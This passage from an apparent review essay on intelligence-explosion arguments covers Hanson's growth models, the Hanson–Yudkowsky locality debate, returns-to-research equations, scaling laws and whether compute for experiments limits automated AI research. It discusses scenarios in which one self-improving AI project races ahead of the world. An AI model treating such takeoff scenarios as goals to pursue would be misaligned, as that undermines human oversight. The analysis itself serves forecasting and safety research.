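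The first bracket adds up everything that improves on its own. Dividing by a number below 1 accounts for reinvestment, because part of the extra output buys more capital and computers, which produce more output in turn. Once computers can do people's jobs, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The world economy now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Labour, which investment once could not increase, now gets cheaper every year.

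The result is fairly robust. If some jobs remain that only humans can do, and they keep 0.05 of labour's original 0.25, the economy still doubles every 27 months. Wages rise at first because computers make the remaining human jobs more valuable, but later wages can fall about as fast as computer prices. Hanson also considers a version in which computers take over one type of job after another. In his example, their share of all job types rises from a quarter to three-quarters in four years.

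But this model has no recursive self-improvement, because technology and computer prices improve at fixed rates, however many machines are at work. Hanson chose fixed rates so that nobody could blame his dramatic conclusion on a peculiar assumption. He also tried a variant in which both improve with experience of production, set up to give the familiar 16-year doubling time. When he moved 0.009 of labour's 0.25 over to computers, the doubling time fell to 13 months, compared with 14 years for the same change in the main model. Moving 0.01 left no steady growth rate, only continual acceleration. A result this sensitive to the third decimal place is useless as a forecast, but it suggests that the outcome depends almost entirely on how research responds to growth.

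Hanson also cited his own extrapolation of economic history, which gave a median date of around 2025 for a jump to an economy that doubles every one or two years. The world economy still grows by only a few per cent a year, which counts against the extrapolation, though he had attached a large uncertainty to it. The model is unaffected because it applies only once machines can replace most human labour.

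### Thousands of small insights or a few deep ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts in which the two argued about AI takeoff in late 2008. They disagreed mainly about what they called *locality*. Yudkowsky expected one AI system in one project to leave everybody else behind, while Hanson expected a whole industry to speed up together. Speed as such was less at issue, since Hanson himself thought that history pointed to a transition, sometime in the next century, to global growth a hundred or a thousand times faster.

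Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to take over most of the world's industries by developing a set of tools that help improve one another. The closest real case he knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to make better tools for toolmakers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small team could outpace the rest of the world through tools that improve one another, this one should have. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights to be effective, and these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

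Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because it improved the tools but not the brains that designed them. He saw the same pattern in all of human history, with science building on earlier science while the brain stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite itself could also change the part that did the designing. He argued that if a designer of constant ability has produced steady or accelerating progress, a designer that benefits from its own progress should do far better.

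Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, yet the total still grows exponentially. Anyone can derive acceleration to infinity by modeling just two of those factors and leaving out diminishing returns. For a real explosion, he wrote, the feedback loop would have to be "much stronger than contrary muting effects". This is a good objection to equations like Moravec's, but it doesn't establish how strong the muting effects are.

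By the end, the dispute had narrowed to what makes an AI system better. Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small modular ones. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, developers can trade it, which makes it hard for one project to get far ahead. If architecture matters most, a project that finds a run of deep insights might get far ahead. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he considered far too little for a single system to overtake the world. He estimated that such a system would need around ten billion times the capacity of one person, which would take about 33 such insights.

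Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture consisted mostly of deep insights. He also rejected the comparison with ten billion people, because most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend little of their time on the crucial step of a problem and duplicate much of one another's work. He pointed to obvious flaws in human thinking as evidence that intelligence could go well beyond the human level. Hanson answered that such flaws prove that improvements exist, but not that anyone can find many powerful ones quickly. Yudkowsky never really answered that point in the debate. When he finally listed his positions, he said that he was not justifying them.

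Hanson had read Yudkowsky as predicting that an AI would go from weak to dominant within weeks. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that it might take years of work to bring an AI to the critical point and that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument just as well.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to define what the disagreement was about. He called the key quantity the return on *cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve its algorithms or to get faster or more hardware. He again used the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, likening this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

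If k is below 1, improvement soon stops (a "fizzle"). If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which was roughly Hanson's position as Yudkowsky understood it. If k is well above 1 and delays are short, there is an intelligence explosion.

The delays matter as much as k. In the first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by decaying fission products. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled their number every tenth of a second. Ord later made the equivalent point about AI in his work on generation time.

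Nobody could measure k for a machine that didn't exist, so Yudkowsky looked for indirect evidence, including from computer chess. An unchanged chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each fixed gain in Elo rating, which by itself would favour a fizzle, but better algorithms also raised ratings. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations a second. If the two ratings are comparable, that is a lead of 500 points, or odds of about 18 to 1, with a fifth of the computing power. There was a lot of room for better algorithms, but people had to find them, since getting better at chess did not make a program better at writing chess programs.

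His other main example was human evolution. Natural selection doesn't become more effective when the animals it produces become more intelligent, so the time it takes to produce successive gains in intelligence is some indication of how hard they are. By his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from there to modern humans took 1.8 million. If each further gain had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

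Yudkowsky uses population genetics to answer the objection that selection for intelligence may have become much more intense along the way, hiding the rising difficulty. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes 768 generations in a population of 100,000. At 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If helpful mutations had become much less valuable as brains improved, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

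This argument is ingenious, but it measures reproductive success rather than skill at designing minds. Yudkowsky accepts that the two could differ if, for example, people competed to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverer. A small change to the brain that made culture possible could also have brought an enormous benefit once, without implying that the next small change would do the same. And calling the two steps comparable gains requires a scale for intelligence, for which he relied on signs such as brain size and preserved tools.

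Yudkowsky's brief example of the chip maker Intel has held up best. Intel had to put exponentially more researchers and money into each generation of processors, but processor speed doubled in less time than the investment did. Yudkowsky argued from this that if research got harder quickly enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers could never have kept up exponential progress in chips, but they did.

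He acknowledged that little of this was formal and agreed with Sandberg that nobody had yet modelled an intelligence explosion itself. He proposed that each side write down its growth curves so that others could test them against history and discard the ones that failed. He expected this to yield only a few crude yes-or-no answers. He was already confident that the answer on an explosion would be yes, but without a model, his confidence rested on informal argument.

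### The idea-production equation

Economists already had an equation that would do much of the job. Charles Jones had introduced it in 1995, in a theory in which growth in technology depends on having more and more researchers, because ideas get harder to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and represents duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, for example, twice as many researchers produce only 1.52 times as much. (Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008, when he wrote that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.) The exponent β is above 0 and represents the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

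If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as technology advances, so not even exponential growth can last. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow.

AI researchers change this, because better technology increases their number directly. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let C stand for the computing power available. Suppose also that AI does all the research. Then the amount of research labour is

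L = C × A

and substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. Growth is faster than exponential when the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, which happens when the *returns ratio* λ/β is above 1. Since the right-hand side is a power of A, any ratio above 1 also makes the growth singular. Tom Davidson and colleagues used this set-up in 2026 for AI that matches people at research and development.

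The threshold comes from how the time per doubling changes. When A doubles, the next doubling requires 2^β times as much research output, but the AI workforce has also doubled and produces 2^λ times as much per year. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, this factor is about 0.87. With the values swapped, it is about 1.15. In the table, the first doubling takes a year and computing power stays constant.

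| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Years for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 | 10 | 20.2 |
| Years for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Years to infinity | 7.7 | Never | Never |

The second doubling in the first column takes more than ten months, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean a sudden leap. A ratio below 1 can still allow extraordinary progress, such as a thousandfold gain in efficiency on the same chips within about twenty years.

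The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. Predicting that requires the difference between the exponents as well. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the time to infinity is 15 years instead of 7.7.

The model measures efficiency, so it does not need a number for intelligence. Ord points out that it therefore describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that an actual model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But the equation treats labour as the only input that research needs more of. If experiments need research compute that is hard to add, the extra workers may spend much of their time waiting, and growth could be slower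 than the model predicts.

### What past research implies about the ratio

The returns ratio is easiest to measure when progress is steady. The growth rate of technology (A) is δ × L^λ × A^(−β), where L is research effort. This rate can stay constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L is then λ/β, which is the returns ratio, or the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

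The best-known historical figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom with Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research was becoming less productive nearly everywhere they looked, but at very different rates. For computer chips, they compared transistor density with the industry's research spending, adjusted for researchers' wages. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about every two years, for roughly 21 doublings in all. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings, so the returns ratio was about 5.

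This largely settles the argument between Bostrom and Thorstad about Moore's law. Thorstad was right that the effort behind it was far from constant. But each doubling took only about 15% more research effort than the one before, and Solomonoff's loop keeps accelerating as long as the increase is less than 100%. Yudkowsky's remark about Intel holds up too. If artificial researchers had done all the work on chips, and their number had risen in proportion to transistor density, these returns would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate, at least until another part of the loop, such as building factories, failed to keep up.

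In the American economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity has grown no faster. Bloom and his colleagues calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That corresponds to a returns ratio of about a third, which is far too low for a feedback loop to accelerate.

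The outcome therefore depends on whether AI research is more like chip design or the whole economy. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reviewed ways of estimating the exponents and applied some of them to software. One case was Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good public records of who tried what. Its estimated ratio was a little below 1. This estimate takes into account the work that went into improving the program, which Yudkowsky's chess example did not measure.

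Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the returns to AI software research may well be high enough to overcome its rising difficulty. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Even when AI does all the work, progress slows down if this value is below 1. Because the central value is close to that threshold and the range is wide, acceleration is a serious possibility but not a safe prediction.

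All these figures describe research by people, and there are good reasons to expect a different ratio for AI. Some of these reasons point to a lower ratio. The number of AI researchers has grown along with the computing power they use for experiments, so part of the progress that the estimates credit to extra people may have come from extra chips. Copies of one model may also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a million copies might duplicate one another's work more than a million people would. Efficiency must also have some limit, since every task takes some computation. A ratio that starts above 1 can fall below it as the easier savings run out, and the acceleration would then end long before any date at which the equation reaches infinity.

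Other differences raise the ratio. AI workers could instantly share everything they learn, as Solomonoff expected, and wouldn't need years of training. The historical record also contains almost no variation in researchers' intelligence. Yudkowsky noted that "essentially constant human brain architectures" have produced all known technological progress. The equation can represent a larger workforce but not a more intelligent one, so it misses his point in the 2008 debate that four chimpanzees don't equal one human. If more intelligent systems find ideas that no number of weaker ones would, estimates from human research are too low, and historical data can't show by how much.

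### Where progress in AI has come from

The years since 2008 provide a fairer test of locality. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that one project can get far ahead only if its improvements don't spread to others, and he took this to be the crux. Australia had more knowledge with which to produce further knowledge, but China was growing faster because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Yudkowsky then described two extreme scenarios in enough detail to check them.

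| Feature | One project pulls ahead | The whole field advances together | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them freely | Nearly all leading language models are variants of one design |
| Research results | Mostly secret | Mostly published or sold | Mostly public at first, much more secret in recent years |
| Leading projects | Few | Many | A handful, with others close behind |
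| Source of improvement | One AI's changes to itself | The whole field | The whole field, with AI doing more and more of the work |
| Leads | A few days turn into a huge gap | Laggards catch up | Laggards have often caught up within months |

Overall, Hanson's picture fits the evidence better. Researchers at Google published the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and their competitors built businesses on it. OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one and published its weights and an account of its training. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

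Hanson was also closer to the truth about content. He complained in 2008 that researchers wasted their energy on new architectures for systems "starved for content", and progress sped up greatly when companies trained a fairly simple architecture on trillions of words. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need only a small group of programmers as its teachers, at least at first. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and the content didn't arrive that way. Yudkowsky objected that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not a stock of things already known, and systems that learn have since far surpassed Cyc.

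Two features of Yudkowsky's local scenario have become more realistic: a handful of companies lead the field, and they publish much less than they used to. Hanson described the typical local scenario as one in which a small team starts with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Today's leaders, by contrast, spend tens of billions of dollars, so one of them could get ahead of its rivals without the extraordinary efficiency that Hanson found so implausible.

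The part of Yudkowsky's prediction about an AI that can strongly improve itself without people has also not been tested yet. He expected the returns on reinvestment to be large enough to outweigh all the other factors in the table. But the faster progress of chess programs after developers began to share their code had already made him less sure that one system would win.

Yudkowsky, however, asked the more important question, which was whether reinvested ability brings a large enough return. Hanson's main model took technical progress as given, so it couldn't determine whether progress speeds up further progress. Economists now study Yudkowsky's question with their own equation, where, for the amount of AI labour, it is the same as asking whether λ/β is above 1.

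The ratio of λ to β also affects locality. If it is above 1, a small head start grows into a large one, unless the laggard can copy what the leader has found. Suppose two projects follow the same curve three months apart and share nothing, and the first doubling takes a year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the leader's software is 17% more efficient than its rival's at the start, 1.8 times as efficient after the leader has improved a thousandfold, and 8 times as efficient after a millionfold improvement. With the exponents swapped, the lead shrinks from 21% at the start to 5% after a thousandfold improvement.

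## Compute and experiments as limits on software progress

The idea-production equation leaves out research compute, the computing power that researchers use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Early writers on the intelligence explosion mostly left experiments out of their models or expected hardware to be plentiful.

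### Plentiful hardware and slow software

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument that Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge had each made in some form. The argument was that computing power beyond that of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that someone would then probably write software of human ability within another twenty years. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

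The argument fails if software is the hard part. In a 2010 blog post about the work, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress depended on steps that have to happen one after another. Extra researchers help little with these, because each step has to wait for the previous experiment to finish.

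This implies that an explosion would be gradual if human-level AI arrived early and sudden if it arrived late. If the software takes a long time to develop, hardware will have improved far beyond what human-level AI needs, so its developers can run huge numbers of copies at once. This surplus is called a *hardware overhang*. If the software arrives early, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the hardware its developers can afford, and an explosion can at first proceed only as fast as they acquire more.

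Sandberg counted experiments among the reasons AI might arrive late, but the only use he gave for hardware after its arrival was running more or better AIs. Other early work did the same. A Gödel machine searches for proofs and a seed AI rewrites its own source code, which takes a lot of thinking but few large experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Solomonoff and Moravec already treated AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency. Their equations don't include any computing power used to test ideas.

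The actual outcome was a mixture of Sandberg's two cases. Companies train their best models with about as much hardware as they can afford, as in the early case. But training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the same hardware can run many copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI does research at expert level for about today's running costs, a single leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The company would then have an overhang of research labour, but no overhang of chips for experiments.

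### What scaling laws say about compute

Sandberg thought that the link between better hardware and better AI was fairly weak in many fields. For language models it turned out to be strong and unusually regular. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's error from the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power. The error here is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Part of it is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls as a power of the training compute:

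loss − irreducible loss ∝ 1 / compute^α

The exponent α is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found a value of 0.093 in their experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, using different data, found 0.154 in a 2022 study. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the first exponent and 90 times as much with the second. Each equal step of improvement therefore requires multiplying compute again, as Yudkowsky had noticed with chess programs.

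Hoffmann's Chinchilla scaling law is still the basic one for the first stage of training, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Companies have published much less about how reinforcement learning scales. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and this pattern roughly holds over many orders of magnitude. Fifteen points is nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

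Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, so these steep requirements have not stopped progress. They matter more for an explosion driven by software alone, in which the number of chips stays fixed and better algorithms have to substitute for extra chips. Most models assume that they can, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result seems as good as twice the compute.

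The history of scaling laws also shows that small experiments can mislead. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger network. Hoffmann's team found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the earlier study. The two approaches give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team tested and differ only at larger scales.

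### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers and removed one later invention at a time, such as a better optimiser or a different way of encoding word order. Most of these inventions saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

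Gundlach and colleagues found the missing progress by varying the scale of training. Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run, and extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's adds a factor of 3.7. Together the two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

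These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the 2023 compute level from fitted curves that start at about a millionth of it. Their reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and it omits reinforcement learning and everything invented since 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the original estimate, reported that changes in the scaling exponents had a negligible effect. That conclusion came from fitting curves to published models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs side by side, which is a more direct test.

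If they are right, part of what researchers have measured as a steady flow of new ideas was an old idea yielding larger gains as budgets grew. Their example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient variant of the design. The series gains 63% in efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are. Nobody invents anything during the series, so a company that automated its research but stopped adding chips would lose this kind of progress.

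Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T both start at 1, a thousandfold improvement in the algorithms leaves capability at 1. Ten times the compute then raises it to 100, because the extra compute lets the better algorithms contribute. Real algorithms surely depend less on scale than this, but the formula shows how software could keep improving on paper without raising capability.

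They also reply that algorithms may have favoured large scales because companies kept scaling up and had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this *directed technical change*. The reply is plausible, but we can't test it against the record of the past decade, because the largest developers never had to work with fixed compute for long.

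### When extra researchers run out of chips

How much labour can achieve with fixed compute depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that the speed of progress is

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, ten times the labour with the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies the speed by about 3.5 again, so there is no limit to how fast progress can become.

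With an elasticity below 1, there is a limit. If it is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, the speed is

2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

Ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the speed, and no amount of labour gives more than twice the speed. The table applies the same kind of formula to other elasticities, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
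|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

The first column of speeds varies little, so observing a modest increase in labour reveals little about the effect of an enormous one.

With compute fixed, the conditions for an explosion again change at an elasticity of 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives them for AI that can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, compute stops mattering in the long run and the returns ratio only has to be above 1, as in the labour-only model. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the returns ratio multiplied by labour's share has to be above 1. With a share of 0.55, the ratio would have to exceed 1.8, well above the central estimate of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used. If the elasticity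 is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that each company chose the mix of staff and compute that minimized the cost of its research. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that does this uses more compute per employee, and the elasticity is the strength of this response.

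The first version of the model counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute and an intelligence explosion is possible.

The second version, which counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

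The two versions disagree because one uses the price of raw compute and the other uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the largest models. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input is a good replacement for a more expensive one. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive, even though each calculation cost less. By the second measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

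Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimated response, because it multiplies every figure by the same number. But holding it constant is a problem, because it implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and that number is the input Whitfill and Wu meant to study in the second version. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

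The first version has a different weakness, which is that its result depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu write that their results were qualitatively similar in every robustness check, but with another method the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. The difference may not matter much in practice, since with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow progress to become about 300 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu both later joined Cunningham's project, which describes the findings as inconclusive.

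### Better, smaller and cheaper experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the most detailed reply to the compute objection. Sceptics had borrowed estimates from other industries of how easily labour can substitute for capital. One study of American manufacturing put this elasticity of substitution at 0.7, which would limit AI software progress to five or six times its present speed. Forethought objects that such studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion might change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

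Cleverer researchers could get more out of each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, designing tests that answer several questions at once, and stopping a run as soon as it was clearly failing. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researcher quality matters a great deal even when the number of chips stays the same.

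Researchers could also use smaller experiments. A research budget equal to one full-sized training run covers a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size. If researchers learned to predict large results from runs a tenth of that size, they could do ten thousand. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson considers it a key question whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. The record is mixed. Scaling laws are successful predictions from small runs, but Kaplan's recipe was wrong, and the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models than in large ones. An idea that harms small models but helps large ones would be even harder to discover this way.

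Forethought's third reply is that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that capability. They can also run twice as many artificial researchers if the software for running models improves equally. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither limits the other, and the returns ratio again determines the outcome, whatever the elasticity.

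But this reply works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability. If they need experiments close in size to their best models, more efficient algorithms don't help, because the best models use those algorithms too and the ratio of experiment size to model size stays the same. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken the reply further, since an algorithm that saves compute only at large scale doesn't reduce the compute that small experiments need.

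Forethought answers that the world could run far fewer of these near-frontier experiments in 2025 than ten years earlier, because the largest training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim. It is less convincing if much of the measured progress came from scaling up old ideas, because the growth in training runs could then have hidden a slowdown in finding new ones.

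Forethought concludes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is probably between 0.83 and 1, so limited compute would barely slow software progress at first but might become a serious constraint later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year on existing hardware. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

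Waiting for results can slow software progress, separately from any limit on the supply of chips. Leading training runs can take three months or more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though how far this can go is unclear.

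In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing data are shakier than most people realise. Companies could learn much more about how much compute and experiments limit software progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or using AI workers instead of human staff to save money. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

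### The early arguments with compute added

Leaving out compute matters most for the scenario in which a program reaches superintelligence by reasoning on a fixed computer. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, adding more artificial researchers eventually contributes almost nothing, and progress slows as new ideas get harder to find. Good's argument also leaves out compute. A machine may be a better designer than any person and still have to wait for the same chips to test its designs.

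Solomonoff's loop is less vulnerable to a shortage of compute for experiments, although he didn't mention experiments either. In his equations, better researchers make computing cheaper, which would also make experiments cheaper. If the compute for running researchers and the compute for testing their ideas grow at the same rate, neither becomes scarce relative to the other. The loop then depends on how fast people can design chips and build factories.

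A speed limit can also be very high. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency requires 1.32 times as much research as the last (a β of 0.4), and that the next doubling would take a year at today's research speed. Ten doublings would then take 47 years at that speed. If unlimited labour immediately brought research to the maximum speed for an elasticity of 0.5, the ten doublings would take 23 years. With an elasticity of 0.83, they would take about 18 months. Progress slows after the initial jump in both cases, so neither meets the usual definition of an intelligence explosion, but a thousandfold improvement in 18 months would alarm most people who worry about one.

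The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so the supply of chips isn't fixed in practice. If labour became abundant and compute were the only limit, research effort would grow about as fast as companies added compute. This resembles Sandberg's early and gradual explosion, except that he expected it to start at roughly the pace of Moore's law, which is less than half as fast.

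Even recent models often leave experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes in detail how AI labour replaces human labour, but leaves the possible shortage of compute for experiments to future research. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised earlier analyses for ignoring algorithms that depend on scale. It also found that some of them had underestimated how fast software was improving. Faster improvement makes an explosion look more likely, so correcting both errors doesn't clearly strengthen or weaken the case for one.

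Most early sceptics did not argue that compute and experiments would limit software progress. Mahoney argued from program length, McDermott from P versus NP and Wiedermann from computability, and none of those arguments concerns the resources that experiments require. Hanson came closer when he insisted that useful systems need thousands of small insights, since such insights usually come from trying things out. Sandberg came closest by listing experiments and hardware among the possible bottlenecks, but he was asking which of them mattered most, and Loosemore and Goertzel thought they had refuted the whole list.

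The direct criticism of the hardware argument, that fast computers would not by themselves lead to good AI software, looks weaker in hindsight. Much of the progress since then has come from giving fairly simple methods far more computing power, and AI research is now short of compute largely because compute has proved so useful.

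## Measured effects of AI on AI research

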